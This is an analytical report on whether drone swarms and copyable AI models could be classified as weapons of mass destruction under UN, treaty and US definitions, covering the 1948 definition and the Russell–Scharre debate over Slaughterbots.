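# Should scalable autonomous AI systems fall under weapons of mass destruction frameworks?

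## What the question means, and why number matters

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD), in United Nations usage since 1948, is a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or a future weapon of comparable destructive effect. In everyday diplomacy the term mostly means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the three covered by *Weapons of mass destruction*, an overview from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Each has its own treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and bring about disarmament. It has 191 parties, including five recognised nuclear-weapon States, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has 189 parties, was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of WMD, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons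 Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for its 193 parties, and the last declared stockpiles were destroyed in 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical weapons and security threats*.

States wrote WMD law with powerful single weapons in mind. UNODA notes that one nuclear weapon can destroy a whole city and potentially kill millions. Chemical weapons fit that description less well. Those of the First World War were mostly commercial chemicals in standard grenades and artillery shells, and an army had to use a great many of them. But the treaties classify weapons by kind, regardless of number, so even a single nerve-gas shell is a chemical weapon, while rifles are not WMD however many an army buys.

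Scalable autonomous AI systems are hard to classify that way. A system is scalable if its user can do more harm just by adding units, at little extra cost and with few or no extra people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that drone swarms should be treated as WMD because they have this property. Each unit may be weak and cheap, but together the units can do as much harm as a recognised WMD. The dispute is over whether WMD law can or should take account of this total harm.

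### Many weapons, many copies

The phrase "scalable autonomous AI systems" covers two things. The first is physical, and consists of armed drones and similar machines in large numbers. Each is an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Several drones may form a swarm, in which they communicate and adjust their behaviour towards a shared objective. The harm can add up without this coordination, since a thousand drones flying separately carry as many warheads as a thousand in a swarm.

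The other is software. A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. A copy set up as an AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. It has no warhead, so any deaths it caused would be indirect, for example through breaking into a hospital network or helping a person make a poison. Its path to casualties is therefore longer than a drone's and much harder to quantify.

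Diplomats already deal with military AI and the dangers of civilian AI separately. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the SIPRI yearbook, covers them in separate sections because different bodies handle them. A group of governmental experts in Geneva has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017, while UN members agreed in 2025 to set up an international scientific panel for civilian AI.

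Militaries have had autonomous weapons for decades. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the standard definition, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, covers missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles, and even landmines. Landmines are not considered weapons of mass destruction. If newer systems deserve different treatment, the reason must be what happens when one person can launch or run thousands of them.

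### Harm, cost and operators

Three small formulas describe that. Let *N* be the number of units, *p* the chance that a unit succeeds and *h* the harm per success. Let *F* be a fixed cost that the attacker pays once, *c* the cost of each unit and *m* the number of operators per unit. Then:

expected aggregate harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

total cost = *F* + *N* × *c*

people needed = *N* × *m*

The product *p* × *h* is the per-weapon lethality, the number of people one weapon can be expected to kill in one use.

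Suppose a device has a 30% chance of killing one person, so its expected toll is 0.3 deaths. Suppose also that the law counted anything with an expected toll of at least 1,000 deaths as mass destruction, though none of the three treaties contains such a number. If each device were assessed separately, none would qualify, but 3,334 of them together would exceed the threshold.

If 4,000 people each have a rifle, with the same 0.3 expected deaths per rifle, the expected total is again 1,200. But *m* is now 1, so the attack needs 4,000 shooters, whom someone has to recruit, arm and trust to keep quiet. A drone that needs its own pilot also has an *m* of 1, whatever it carries. If a single controller can launch all 4,000 devices, *m* is 1/4,000. Autonomy reduces the number of people who must agree to take part, even when the number of weapons and the expected toll stay the same.

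The average cost per unit falls as more units are made, and this effect is more extreme for AI models than for physical devices. Suppose that developing a device costs $2 million and building each one costs $1,000. Ten devices then cost $201,000 apiece, and 4,000 cost $1,500 apiece. For an AI model, the training run is a very large fixed cost, and each copy costs only the computing time it uses. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them from a developer that publishes them, avoids most of the fixed cost.

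### Where the multiplication breaks down

The harm formula uses the same *p* for the first unit and the four-thousandth, but *p* often differs between them, sometimes because the later units have little left to do. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated underwater searches by groups of autonomous vehicles, some of which were lost. When the vehicles could share data, the area they covered rose steeply with their number and then levelled off near 100%. Similarly, an attacker with more drones than targets gains little by adding more.

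Units can also interfere with one another, and among AI agents that have to confer, this problem grows quickly with their number. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 4,000 form almost eight million. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of AI agents running on one language model improved up to a point as they grew, then got worse, while the amount of text they processed rose with the square of their number. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, fell by about 27% between one copy and eight. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) puts the limit lower, at three or four agents on a fixed computing budget, because beyond that each agent's share is too small for good reasoning. For groups like these, the cost formula needs an additional term that grows with *N*².

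None of this applies to an attacker whose copies work alone. A thousand AI agents that each try to defraud a different victim do not need to communicate, so the simple formulas are much more accurate for them.

Identical units have another problem, which is that they share their faults. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a correction from survey statistics to measure it. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two units, with 0 for independent units and 1 for units that always agree, then *N* units are worth only this many independent ones:

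effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* stays constant as the group grows, the effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small open model answer exam questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies had an effective number of about 1.2, and they agreed almost completely even before seeing each other's answers. On mathematical word problems, the effective number was about 1.8 for copies that debated and about 6 for copies that only rechecked their own work. Mixing models from different developers raised the limit on the effective number, but changing how the copies communicated did not.

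Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, likewise found that two differing AI agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found this pattern in open-ended work. Going from three AI agents to seven cut an index of distinct ideas per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the group's total grew only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

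How far this carries over to an attack is uncertain. Bertalanič and Fortuna, like Yang and colleagues, worked mainly with small open models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Pooling answers to a single question is also the kind of task on which sameness hurts most.

For weapons, correlation matters in a less obvious way. It leaves the expected toll of the 4,000 invented devices at 1,200 and changes the odds around that figure:

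- If the devices fail independently of one another, the toll will almost certainly land between 1,100 and 1,300.
- If *ρ* is just 0.01, the effective number drops from 4,000 to about 98, and there is roughly one chance in seven that the toll stays below 1,000.
- If a single software flaw decides the outcome for every device at once, there is a 30% chance of 4,000 deaths and a 70% chance of none.

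The owner of a uniform fleet is taking a gamble, and a defender who finds the flaw may stop the whole attack. But this should be little comfort to a lawmaker worried about worst cases, because the worst case has roughly tripled.

The simple product can also underestimate the harm when there are defenders. In another simulation by Clark and colleagues, defending drones flew out to meet drones attacking a target, and the result flipped at a threshold. By the fitted formula, about 83 defenders are enough against 50 attackers with equal weapons, but if 100 attack, about half of them survive. Doubling the attack from 50 to 100 therefore does far more than double the harm. The range of the defenders' weapons mattered even more. When it fell below a critical value, the attacking force was as effective as one ten to a hundred times larger.

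A defender then needs to know how fast the defence must grow to keep up with the attack. In the simulated battle, it had to grow in proportion. When the attackers scattered and the defenders chased them, the required number of defenders grew only as the two-thirds power of the number of attackers, so eight times as many attackers required four times as many defenders. Preliminary results with optimised flight paths came closer to a cube root, which would require only twice as many. This slower growth helps defenders if it also holds outside the simulation. However, Clark and colleagues claim no universal law, and their battle involved at most 100 attackers, so no one can use their exponents to predict what 4,000 drones would do over a city.

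### A name and a set of duties

Asking whether such systems should "fall under WMD frameworks" combines two questions. One is whether to classify a fleet of cheap drones, or an AI model that someone can copy, as a weapon of mass destruction. The answer depends on what "comparable destructive effect" means, and above all on whether the harm from many units can be added up or each unit must be judged alone. The invented device qualifies only if the harm is added up.

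Calling a drone fleet a weapon of mass destruction would not bring it under any of the three WMD treaties, even if every country agreed on the label, because those treaties cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The label also doesn't carry one fixed set of obligations. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons to all its parties, while five parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly possess nuclear weapons.

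The other question is whether states should have some of the same duties for these systems as they have for WMD, whatever the systems are called. The obvious model is Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which obliges every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-State actors such as terrorist groups. Such duties do not depend on the WMD label, since states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997 without using it.

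A government could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second, or the reverse, because the tests differ. Classification depends on how much harm a system can do. A duty must also be workable, which means that a state needs something to guard, count or license, and that the burden on legitimate users must be bearable. Every drone has to be manufactured, so a state can act on parts, factories and sales, but a model can be copied without a factory, so a duty would have to apply to the weights or to the computing power that runs them.

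## The 1948 UN definition and weapons not yet invented

The UN's one-sentence definition of a weapon of mass destruction dates from August 1948. Diplomats wrote it for a narrow purpose, to decide which of two UN commissions should deal with which weapons. But its last clause covers weapons that nobody had yet invented, so it is the obvious place to look for a rule on drone swarms and AI models.

### Dividing the work between two commissions

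In its first resolution, in January 1946, the General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Some authors therefore date the UN definition to 1946, but the Assembly did not say which other weapons it meant. A year later the Security Council set up the Commission for Conventional Armaments to deal with everything else, so the UN then had to decide which weapons belonged to each commission.

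The second commission's own record, the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments' *Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique* (1948), traces how that happened. A working committee with members from 11 delegations first met, in private, on 20 August 1947. The US delegation proposed a definition at that first meeting, explaining that the Commission needed one to know which arms fell within its competence. The committee adopted a text on 9 September, and the full Commission followed on 12 August 1948. It informed the Security Council that it would deal with all arms and armed forces except atomic weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The latter, it said, should be defined to include four things, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979) gives in English:

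- "atomic explosive weapons";
- "radioactive material weapons";
- "lethal chemical and biological weapons";
- weapons invented later, if they have "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to the other weapons on the list.

The Soviet delegation opposed the definition from the start. It called the division artificial and said it would distract the Commission from practical disarmament and end in deadlock. The Soviets wanted a single programme that would cut conventional forces, ban atomic and other weapons of mass destruction, and destroy existing stocks. They also objected that a restriction applying only to weapons made in the future was too narrow. The Americans replied that atomic energy needed separate treatment because producing it also produces the explosive for a bomb.

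The 1948 definition began as a rule about the mandates of two UN commissions, in a resolution that did not require any state to give up anything. Both commissions had been dissolved by 1952, but governments kept using the definition, and several later treaties use the term "weapons of mass destruction" without defining it.

TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reports that Franklin A. Lindsay, an adviser to the US delegation, proposed a very different definition during the drafting. It would have included any "instrument or invention" able to destroy life and property as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake does. Lindsay's test depends only on the scale of the result, not on the type of weapon. It would suit anyone who wants to add up the harm from many small units, and "invention" is broad enough to include software.

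The Commission did not adopt it, likely in part because a test of scale is a poor way to divide work between two committees. The same type of bomb would belong to one committee or the other depending on how many an air force dropped.

The firebombing of Tokyo was a recent example of this problem in 1947. On the night of 9 March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers burned down a large part of the city, mostly with incendiary bombs weighing a few kilograms each. The raid killed about 100,000 people, while the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki killed roughly 70,000 by the end of that year. Lindsay's definition would have counted incendiary bombs in such numbers as weapons of mass destruction. They were conventional under the definition the Commission adopted, and its clause on future weapons didn't cover them because they already existed.

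The Tokyo raid is the closest historical parallel to a mass attack by cheap drones, and it counts against judging weapons by their combined harm. Diplomats who knew what thousands of weak weapons had done two years earlier still left those weapons off their list. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the diplomats were dividing work between commissions and could leave incendiaries to the conventional commission without thinking them less dangerous.

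### One weapon, and comparable with what?

The clause on future weapons does not define what counts as one weapon. It could be a single munition, a whole system including the launcher and control software, or, most broadly, everything one attacker launches together. A coordinated drone swarm could fairly plausibly count as one weapon in the second sense, while a thousand drones flying separately seem more like a thousand artillery shells. It would be odd to distinguish the two cases this way, since coordination does not increase the number of warheads.

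The definition also requires the weapon itself to have "characteristics" comparable in destructive effect, and the size of a stockpile is ordinarily a fact about its owner. But one could argue that scalability is a characteristic in the same way as range or accuracy, since an engineer has to design a drone so that one person can launch thousands of them. The wording alone does not settle this, and the drafters had no reason to consider it.

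The yardstick is just as unclear. The clause names the atomic bomb "or other weapons mentioned above", and these differ enormously. A radiological weapon might kill nobody on the day of its use, and a single gas shell may kill one person. "Destructive effect" must include killing that leaves buildings standing, since nerve gas breaks no windows, so deaths are a reasonable first measure. Take the invented device from earlier, with 0.3 expected deaths per unit, $2 million in development costs and $1,000 for each unit. To match three real attacks, its owner would need:

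| Attack | Deaths | Devices needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima, 1945 | about 140,000 by the end of the year | about 467,000 | about $469 million |
| Chemical attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | about 5,000 | about 16,700 | about $19 million |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 | 44 | about $2 million |

These figures assume that nobody shoots back and that each device is as likely to succeed as the first. Even so, the choice of measure changes the number of devices required by a factor of more than ten thousand.

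A sensible reading of the definition compares a new type of weapon with what a listed type does in serious use, as at Halabja. If the standard were a single gas shell, a hand grenade would be comparable, and almost every weapon developed since 1948 would qualify. If it were only the atomic bomb, the words "or other weapons mentioned above" would have no function, and chemical weapons would fail the test for their own category. The 5,000 deaths at Halabja were the total from many bombs dropped by Iraqi aircraft. If we measure the harm of chemical weapons over a whole attack, it is hard to see why we should measure the harm of drones one drone at a time. This is the best argument from the text for including drone swarms in the definition.

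The 1948 definition can also reasonably be read to exclude drones with ordinary warheads. Lawyers often interpret general words at the end of a list by the items before them. Everything on the 1948 list kills by nuclear explosion, radiation, poison or disease, while such drones kill by blast and fragments, as grenades do. The text does not settle which reading is correct, so advocates such as the security analyst Zachary Kallenborn have proposed their own tests.

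### What the treaties count

The legal rules on WMD are not based on how lethal each weapon is, though people on both sides of the argument tend to assume they are.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices of any size. In the 1960s the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with the explosive power of 10 or 20 tons of TNT. The largest conventional bomb that the United States dropped on Afghanistan in 2017 had a similar power, equal to about 11 tons. Only the Davy Crockett was a weapon of mass destruction, because its energy came from splitting atoms.

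The chemical and biological weapons treaties define weapons by their intended purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule for toxic or infectious agents. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It lets both treaties cover substances that don't yet exist without amendment, so the 1948 clause isn't needed to cover a newly designed nerve agent or virus.

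The Chemical Weapons Convention covers more than the "lethal" chemical weapons named in the 1948 definition. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. It also bans the use of tear gas as a method of warfare, although tear gas rarely kills.

The role of quantity in WMD law is relevant to drones. A laboratory may have a good reason to hold a few grams of sarin but not a tonne, so the amount is evidence of what the owner intends. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars any state from holding more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, even for permitted purposes. Under WMD law, the total can therefore be used to judge purpose or be capped, but it never determines whether a type of weapon is destructive enough to count as a WMD.

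The same reasoning would work badly for many AI systems, because a large quantity is weak evidence of purpose when large quantities have ordinary uses. Industry makes millions of tonnes of chlorine, which was also one of the first war gases. A company with 10,000 drones may be planning a light show, and one running 10,000 copies of an AI model may be answering customers' emails.

Lethality helps explain why the drafters chose these types of weapon, most obviously the atomic bomb. It explains the choice of chemical weapons less well, since gas caused only about 90,000 of the millions of military deaths in the First World War. Earlier law is part of the reason chemical weapons were included. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states had already banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, although they could still make and store them. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*,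 argues that the resulting loss of legitimacy laid the foundations for eliminating both categories decades later. Armed drones have no similar history of prohibition. Armies use them openly, and few governments consider them illegitimate.

Opponents therefore cannot exclude a drone fleet just because each drone kills few people, since the same is true of gas shells. Proving that the fleet could kill thousands would not bring it under the rules either, because they do not depend on how many people a weapon kills.

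### When a pressure cooker qualifies

US criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction differently from the 1948 UN definition. Section 2332a of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to use one without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so. Its definition covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and also any "destructive device", a term from federal firearms law. That includes bombs, grenades and mines of any size, and missiles with more than a quarter of an ounce (about seven grams) of explosive.

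In April 2013, two brothers set off two homemade pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Prosecutors charged the surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, with using a weapon of mass destruction, and a jury convicted him in 2015, although arms control diplomats would not use that term for a pressure-cooker bomb.

Anyone who attacked a crowd in the United States with a single explosive drone could face the same charge. Small harms don't need to be added up, because each drone qualifies alone. But the American label leads only to a long prison sentence or, if someone dies, possibly execution. It does not oblige anyone to declare a stockpile, admit inspectors or license an export, so a legislature can define the term this broadly with few other consequences.

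The United States does not use a single definition of weapons of mass destruction. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, counted more than 40 with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five basic ones. The Department of Defense had adopted several inconsistent definitions, some of which also differed from the White House's. This mattered in practice because in 2005 the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had put one military command in charge of combating such weapons, and its staff needed to know what their job included. The Commission for Conventional Armaments had faced much the same problem in 1947.

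One definition from US military doctrine combines type and effect. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only those capable of a high order of destruction or mass casualties. Applied to the same four items, the various definitions give very different answers:

| Definition | One pressure-cooker bomb | One nerve-gas shell | 4,000 explosive drones | A copyable AI model |
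|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1948 | No | Yes | Only if the harm is added up | Doubtful |
| Lindsay's proposal | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Yes | No | No |
| US criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes, each of them | No |
| US military doctrine | No | Only if it can cause mass casualties | No | No |

Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition used. The UN's definition is the relevant one for international obligations, and the UN has a procedure for applying it to new weapons.

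### How the UN would name a new type

The procedure dates from the Cold War. In 1975 the Soviet Union, which had opposed the 1948 definition, proposed a treaty against all new types of weapons of mass destruction and new systems of such weapons. The General Assembly supported the idea, and in resolution 31/74 of 1976 it asked the disarmament negotiators in Geneva to continue work on a text with help from government experts. The Soviets later offered examples, including devices that would injure people with infrasound or electromagnetic radiation.

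Western governments objected to a general ban. They argued that a treaty has to define what it prohibits, and that inspectors cannot verify the absence of something nobody can describe. They also thought most of the Soviet examples were speculative or variants of weapons already on the list. They preferred to wait until a specific new weapon could be identified and then negotiate about it. In 1978 the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament accepted parts of both positions. Its final document called for efforts to prohibit new weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles, and allowed for separate agreements on particular types.

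The Soviet side had a fair point that a weapon is easiest to prohibit before anyone has it. Once an army owns a weapon and relies on it, its government has a reason to refuse a ban. But the Western objection is stronger for writing a treaty, because even supporters of a general ban could not produce a definition that a laboratory could use to decide which experiments to stop.

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that decides by consensus, now handles the subject. One item on its agenda covers new types and systems of weapons of mass destruction, together with radiological weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, the Conference had a committee on the item from 1979 to 1992. Much of the committee's work concerned radiological weapons, for which the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted a joint proposal in 1979. The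 committee produced no treaty, even though the UN had listed radiological weapons by name since 1948 and the two superpowers agreed on the basics.

Every three years the General Assembly adopts a resolution to keep the item alive. Belarus has sponsored it since 1996. In the 2017 version, the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), the preamble refers to the 1948 definition and its test of comparable destructive effect. The operative part has six paragraphs, in which the Assembly:

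1. reaffirms that "effective measures should be taken" to prevent new types from emerging;
2. requests the Conference to keep the matter under review and, "when necessary", to recommend specific negotiations on "identified types of such weapons";
3. calls on all states to give "favourable consideration" to any such recommendation as soon as it is made;
4. requests the Secretary-General to send the Conference the relevant documents;
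5. requests the Conference to include any results in its annual reports;
6. puts the item on its own agenda again three years later.

The second paragraph contains the whole mechanism, which follows the Western approach of dealing with one identified type of weapon at a time. It does not require the Conference to examine a candidate weapon. The Assembly has set no threshold of deaths or damage and appointed no scientific panel to decide when a recommendation is "necessary".

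Support for the resolution is nearly universal. The United States broke the consensus in 2005. In 2008 it cast the only vote against the resolution, while 175 states voted in favour and Israel abstained, according to the Acronym Institute. The American delegation said that governments should concentrate on existing problems because no new weapon of mass destruction had appeared since 1948. In 2023 the vote was 180 to 3, with 1 abstention.

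The latest vote came in early November 2026 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament before the Assembly's final vote in plenary. SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, citing the Belarusian foreign ministry, reported 177 votes in favour. Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan were among the 20 co-sponsors. The total was three lower than in 2023, which means little because attendance alone can change it by more than that. In 2008 the same resolution gained eight votes between the committee and the plenary.

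In half a century, this procedure has not named any new weapon of mass destruction. The American explanation, that none has appeared, is partly circular, because the Conference is responsible for determining whether one has. A simpler explanation is that the Conference works by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block a recommendation, including the state developing the weapon. The Conference has not produced a treaty on anything since the nuclear test ban negotiations of the mid-1990s. Belarus's ambassador told it in January 2026 that it remained unable to fulfil its function and that Belarus had no immediate remedy (Belskaya, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*). Belskaya still supported the idea of negotiating a universal treaty on new weapons of mass destruction there, so that a ban would be in place before production began.

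### Could a swarm or an AI model qualify?

A member of the Conference could propose drone swarms as an identified type at any time. The 1948 clause can defensibly be read to support the proposal if one uses Halabja as the benchmark and counts harm per attack. The 1978 document's phrase "new scientific principles" would support it less well, because a swarm combines small aircraft, explosives and computers, all of which existed before, and its newest part is the coordinating software.

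A recommendation to negotiate would then need the agreement of the United States, Russia, China, Ukraine, Israel, Iran and Turkey, which are all members of the Conference on Disarmament and all make military drones. If they agreed, they would still have to negotiate a treaty by consensus, and it would bind only the states that joined it. The argument for banning a weapon before armies depend on it no longer applies to armed drones in general, although it may still apply to very large autonomous swarms.

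Governments have in any case dealt with autonomous weapons separately. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports on a different General Assembly resolution. The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, supports that resolution. Most UN members must have voted for both it and the Belarusian one, and they evidently saw no need to combine them.

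An AI model would be harder to fit under the definition than a swarm. The clause covers "weapons", and a general-purpose model has many uses, most of them harmless. Its developers would say it is no more a weapon than a chemistry textbook or a laptop. A model trained specifically to attack power grids or hospitals would be a better candidate, but its destructive effect would depend on which systems it broke into and how quickly people could restore them.

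Russia made a similar argument about software in 1998, when its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, warned in a letter to the UN Secretary-General that "information weapons" might have an effect comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly took up the subject as a matter of information security and gave it to a series of expert groups. The Conference on Disarmament never recommended negotiations on information weapons as a new type of weapon of mass destruction.

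The Security Council could act faster than the Conference. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members, and it can bind every UN member at once, as it did with Resolution 1540. But that resolution imposed duties only for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, and did not use the 1948 clause on future weapons.

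## The argument that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The best-known argument for calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction is based on how few people an attacker would need. In *Robots in war*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2016) argued that an attacker with a million Kalashnikov rifles needs a million soldiers and something like a whole state to support them, while only a few people would be needed to buy and program a million autonomous weapons.

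### From no operator to mass destruction

Put step by step, the argument runs:

1. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without an operator.
2. A few people can therefore launch as many of these weapons as they can obtain.
3. Enough of them can kill as many people as a recognised weapon of mass destruction.
4. A weapon that lets a few people kill on that scale is a weapon of mass destruction.

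An autonomous weapon, by definition, needs no operator. In Crowder (2017), an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell explained why this removes the limit on how many weapons an attacker can use. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because a program repeats the same task for each one, and the company can add capacity by buying more hardware. Russell said killing would work the same way once machines made the decision. He also thought that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were still more effective. Autonomy becomes necessary only when an attacker wants to launch tens of thousands.

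Whether small drones could match a recognised WMD depends on engineering. In 2022 Russell described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. That lethality is realistic, since Swiss government researchers who tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model head in 2018 concluded that a victim would have very little chance of survival. Russell also wrote that a standard shipping container could hold a million of these weapons, which seems optimistic. A 40-foot container can carry about 27 tonnes, so each drone would have to weigh less than 27 grams, including the explosive. The Black Hornet, a military scouting drone, weighs about 33 grams without any explosive and flies for roughly 25 minutes. An attacker could use several containers or only 100,000 drones, but weapons this small have to be launched close to their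 victims.

Russell considers it self-evident that a system is a weapon of mass destruction if someone can use it to kill a million people by typing a command and pressing return. Few people would dispute the term for an attack of that size. It is less clear that drone swarms as a class deserve it, since most owners would have far fewer than a million drones.

Russell seems to mean only some autonomous weapons. He told Crowder that a treaty might allow autonomy in submarine warfare and air combat, where the danger of mass killing is smaller. In 2022 he discussed a ban on small antipersonnel weapons only. He thought it could remove the threat of mass-killing swarms while the major powers kept their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The argument is most plausible for drones that are cheap, small and designed to kill individual people.

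Russell also meant the comparison with WMD to persuade. He doubted that moral arguments alone would sway governments that distrust one another's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. His precedent was biological weapons. A group of American scientists told President Johnson in 1966 that such weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he had come to believe they would make the United States less secure. A cheap weapon that lets a few people kill thousands is likewise more useful to a weak attacker than to a superpower that already has nuclear weapons.

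### *Slaughterbots* and the exchange with Scharre

Russell turned to film after several years of talks and open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for *Slaughterbots*. The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017 at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons.

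In the film, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies up to it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. He claims that $25 million worth of these drones can kill half a city. For a city of 500,000 people, that would be $100 per death. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and student activists.

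All the drones in the film are computer graphics, but Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce real ones in less than two years. He said this would require no research breakthrough and that even 50% reliability would be good enough. Russia's ambassador at the Geneva meeting called the weapons science fiction and said they were 25 or 30 years away.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, published a critique in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He granted that the film worked well as propaganda but thought it failed badly as an argument for a ban, according to the extract in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where he worked. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces his list of the film's assumptions, which he considered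 questionable at best:

- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody has an effective defence against them;
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre pointed out that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blow holes in walls to let the small ones through, but Scharre replied that defenders can use several layers of protection. He also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists, because the technology for turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon was already too common to control. He was not sure that a ban would cover the drones in the film, since they choose their victims fairly precisely.

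Russell, the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. Russell had gone further the month before, telling Crowder that they automatically become such weapons because an attacker can launch any number of them. The four also argued that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's claim about bans, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

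Russell had sketched the historical argument in the interview with Crowder. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the internet, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention nobody mass-produces them. The treaty works by keeping large quantities off the market. This is a good answer to Scharre's point about terrorists, because if small autonomous weapons are dangerous mainly because of their number, a ban can be worthwhile without preventing every homemade attack.

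A ban needs governments willing to accept it. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments would not, because armies already find autonomous weapons too useful. States have tended to ban weapons that were both inhumane and not very effective, and autonomous weapons are not inherently either. The group therefore proposed limits on how the weapons are used and how autonomous they can be.

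Neither side had good evidence on defences. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive swarms would have to be in position almost everywhere. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he expected people to invent countermeasures, but would not predict whether any would work against millions of drones. Scharre listed several defences without showing that they could stop thousands of drones at once.

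An article on Portside argued that developing drones for selective killing on a mass scale would cost far more than terrorists or most armies could afford. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists a price below one dollar per drone among several conditions for a global catastrophe. Russell's argument does not require drones to be nearly that cheap, because a weapon can cause mass destruction in one city without threatening the whole world.

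Scharre (2018) replied in February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, published on the CNAS website. He thought it unlikely that non-state groups would ever use drones on a scale that could reasonably be called "weapons of mass destruction". He did expect such groups to attack with more drones, greater autonomy and eventually true swarms. Rebels in Syria had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base, and attackers in the Red Sea had used three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker. Scharre added that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because of politics and institutions as much as engineering.

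This implies that such a scale exists. Scharre seems to accept that enough drones in a few people's hands could count as a weapon of mass destruction, but to doubt that terrorists will acquire that many. Most of the disagreement was therefore about factual predictions that events can confirm or refute: whether defences will hold, whether governments will mass-produce small armed drones, whether terrorists can get them, and whether a ban would reduce their number.

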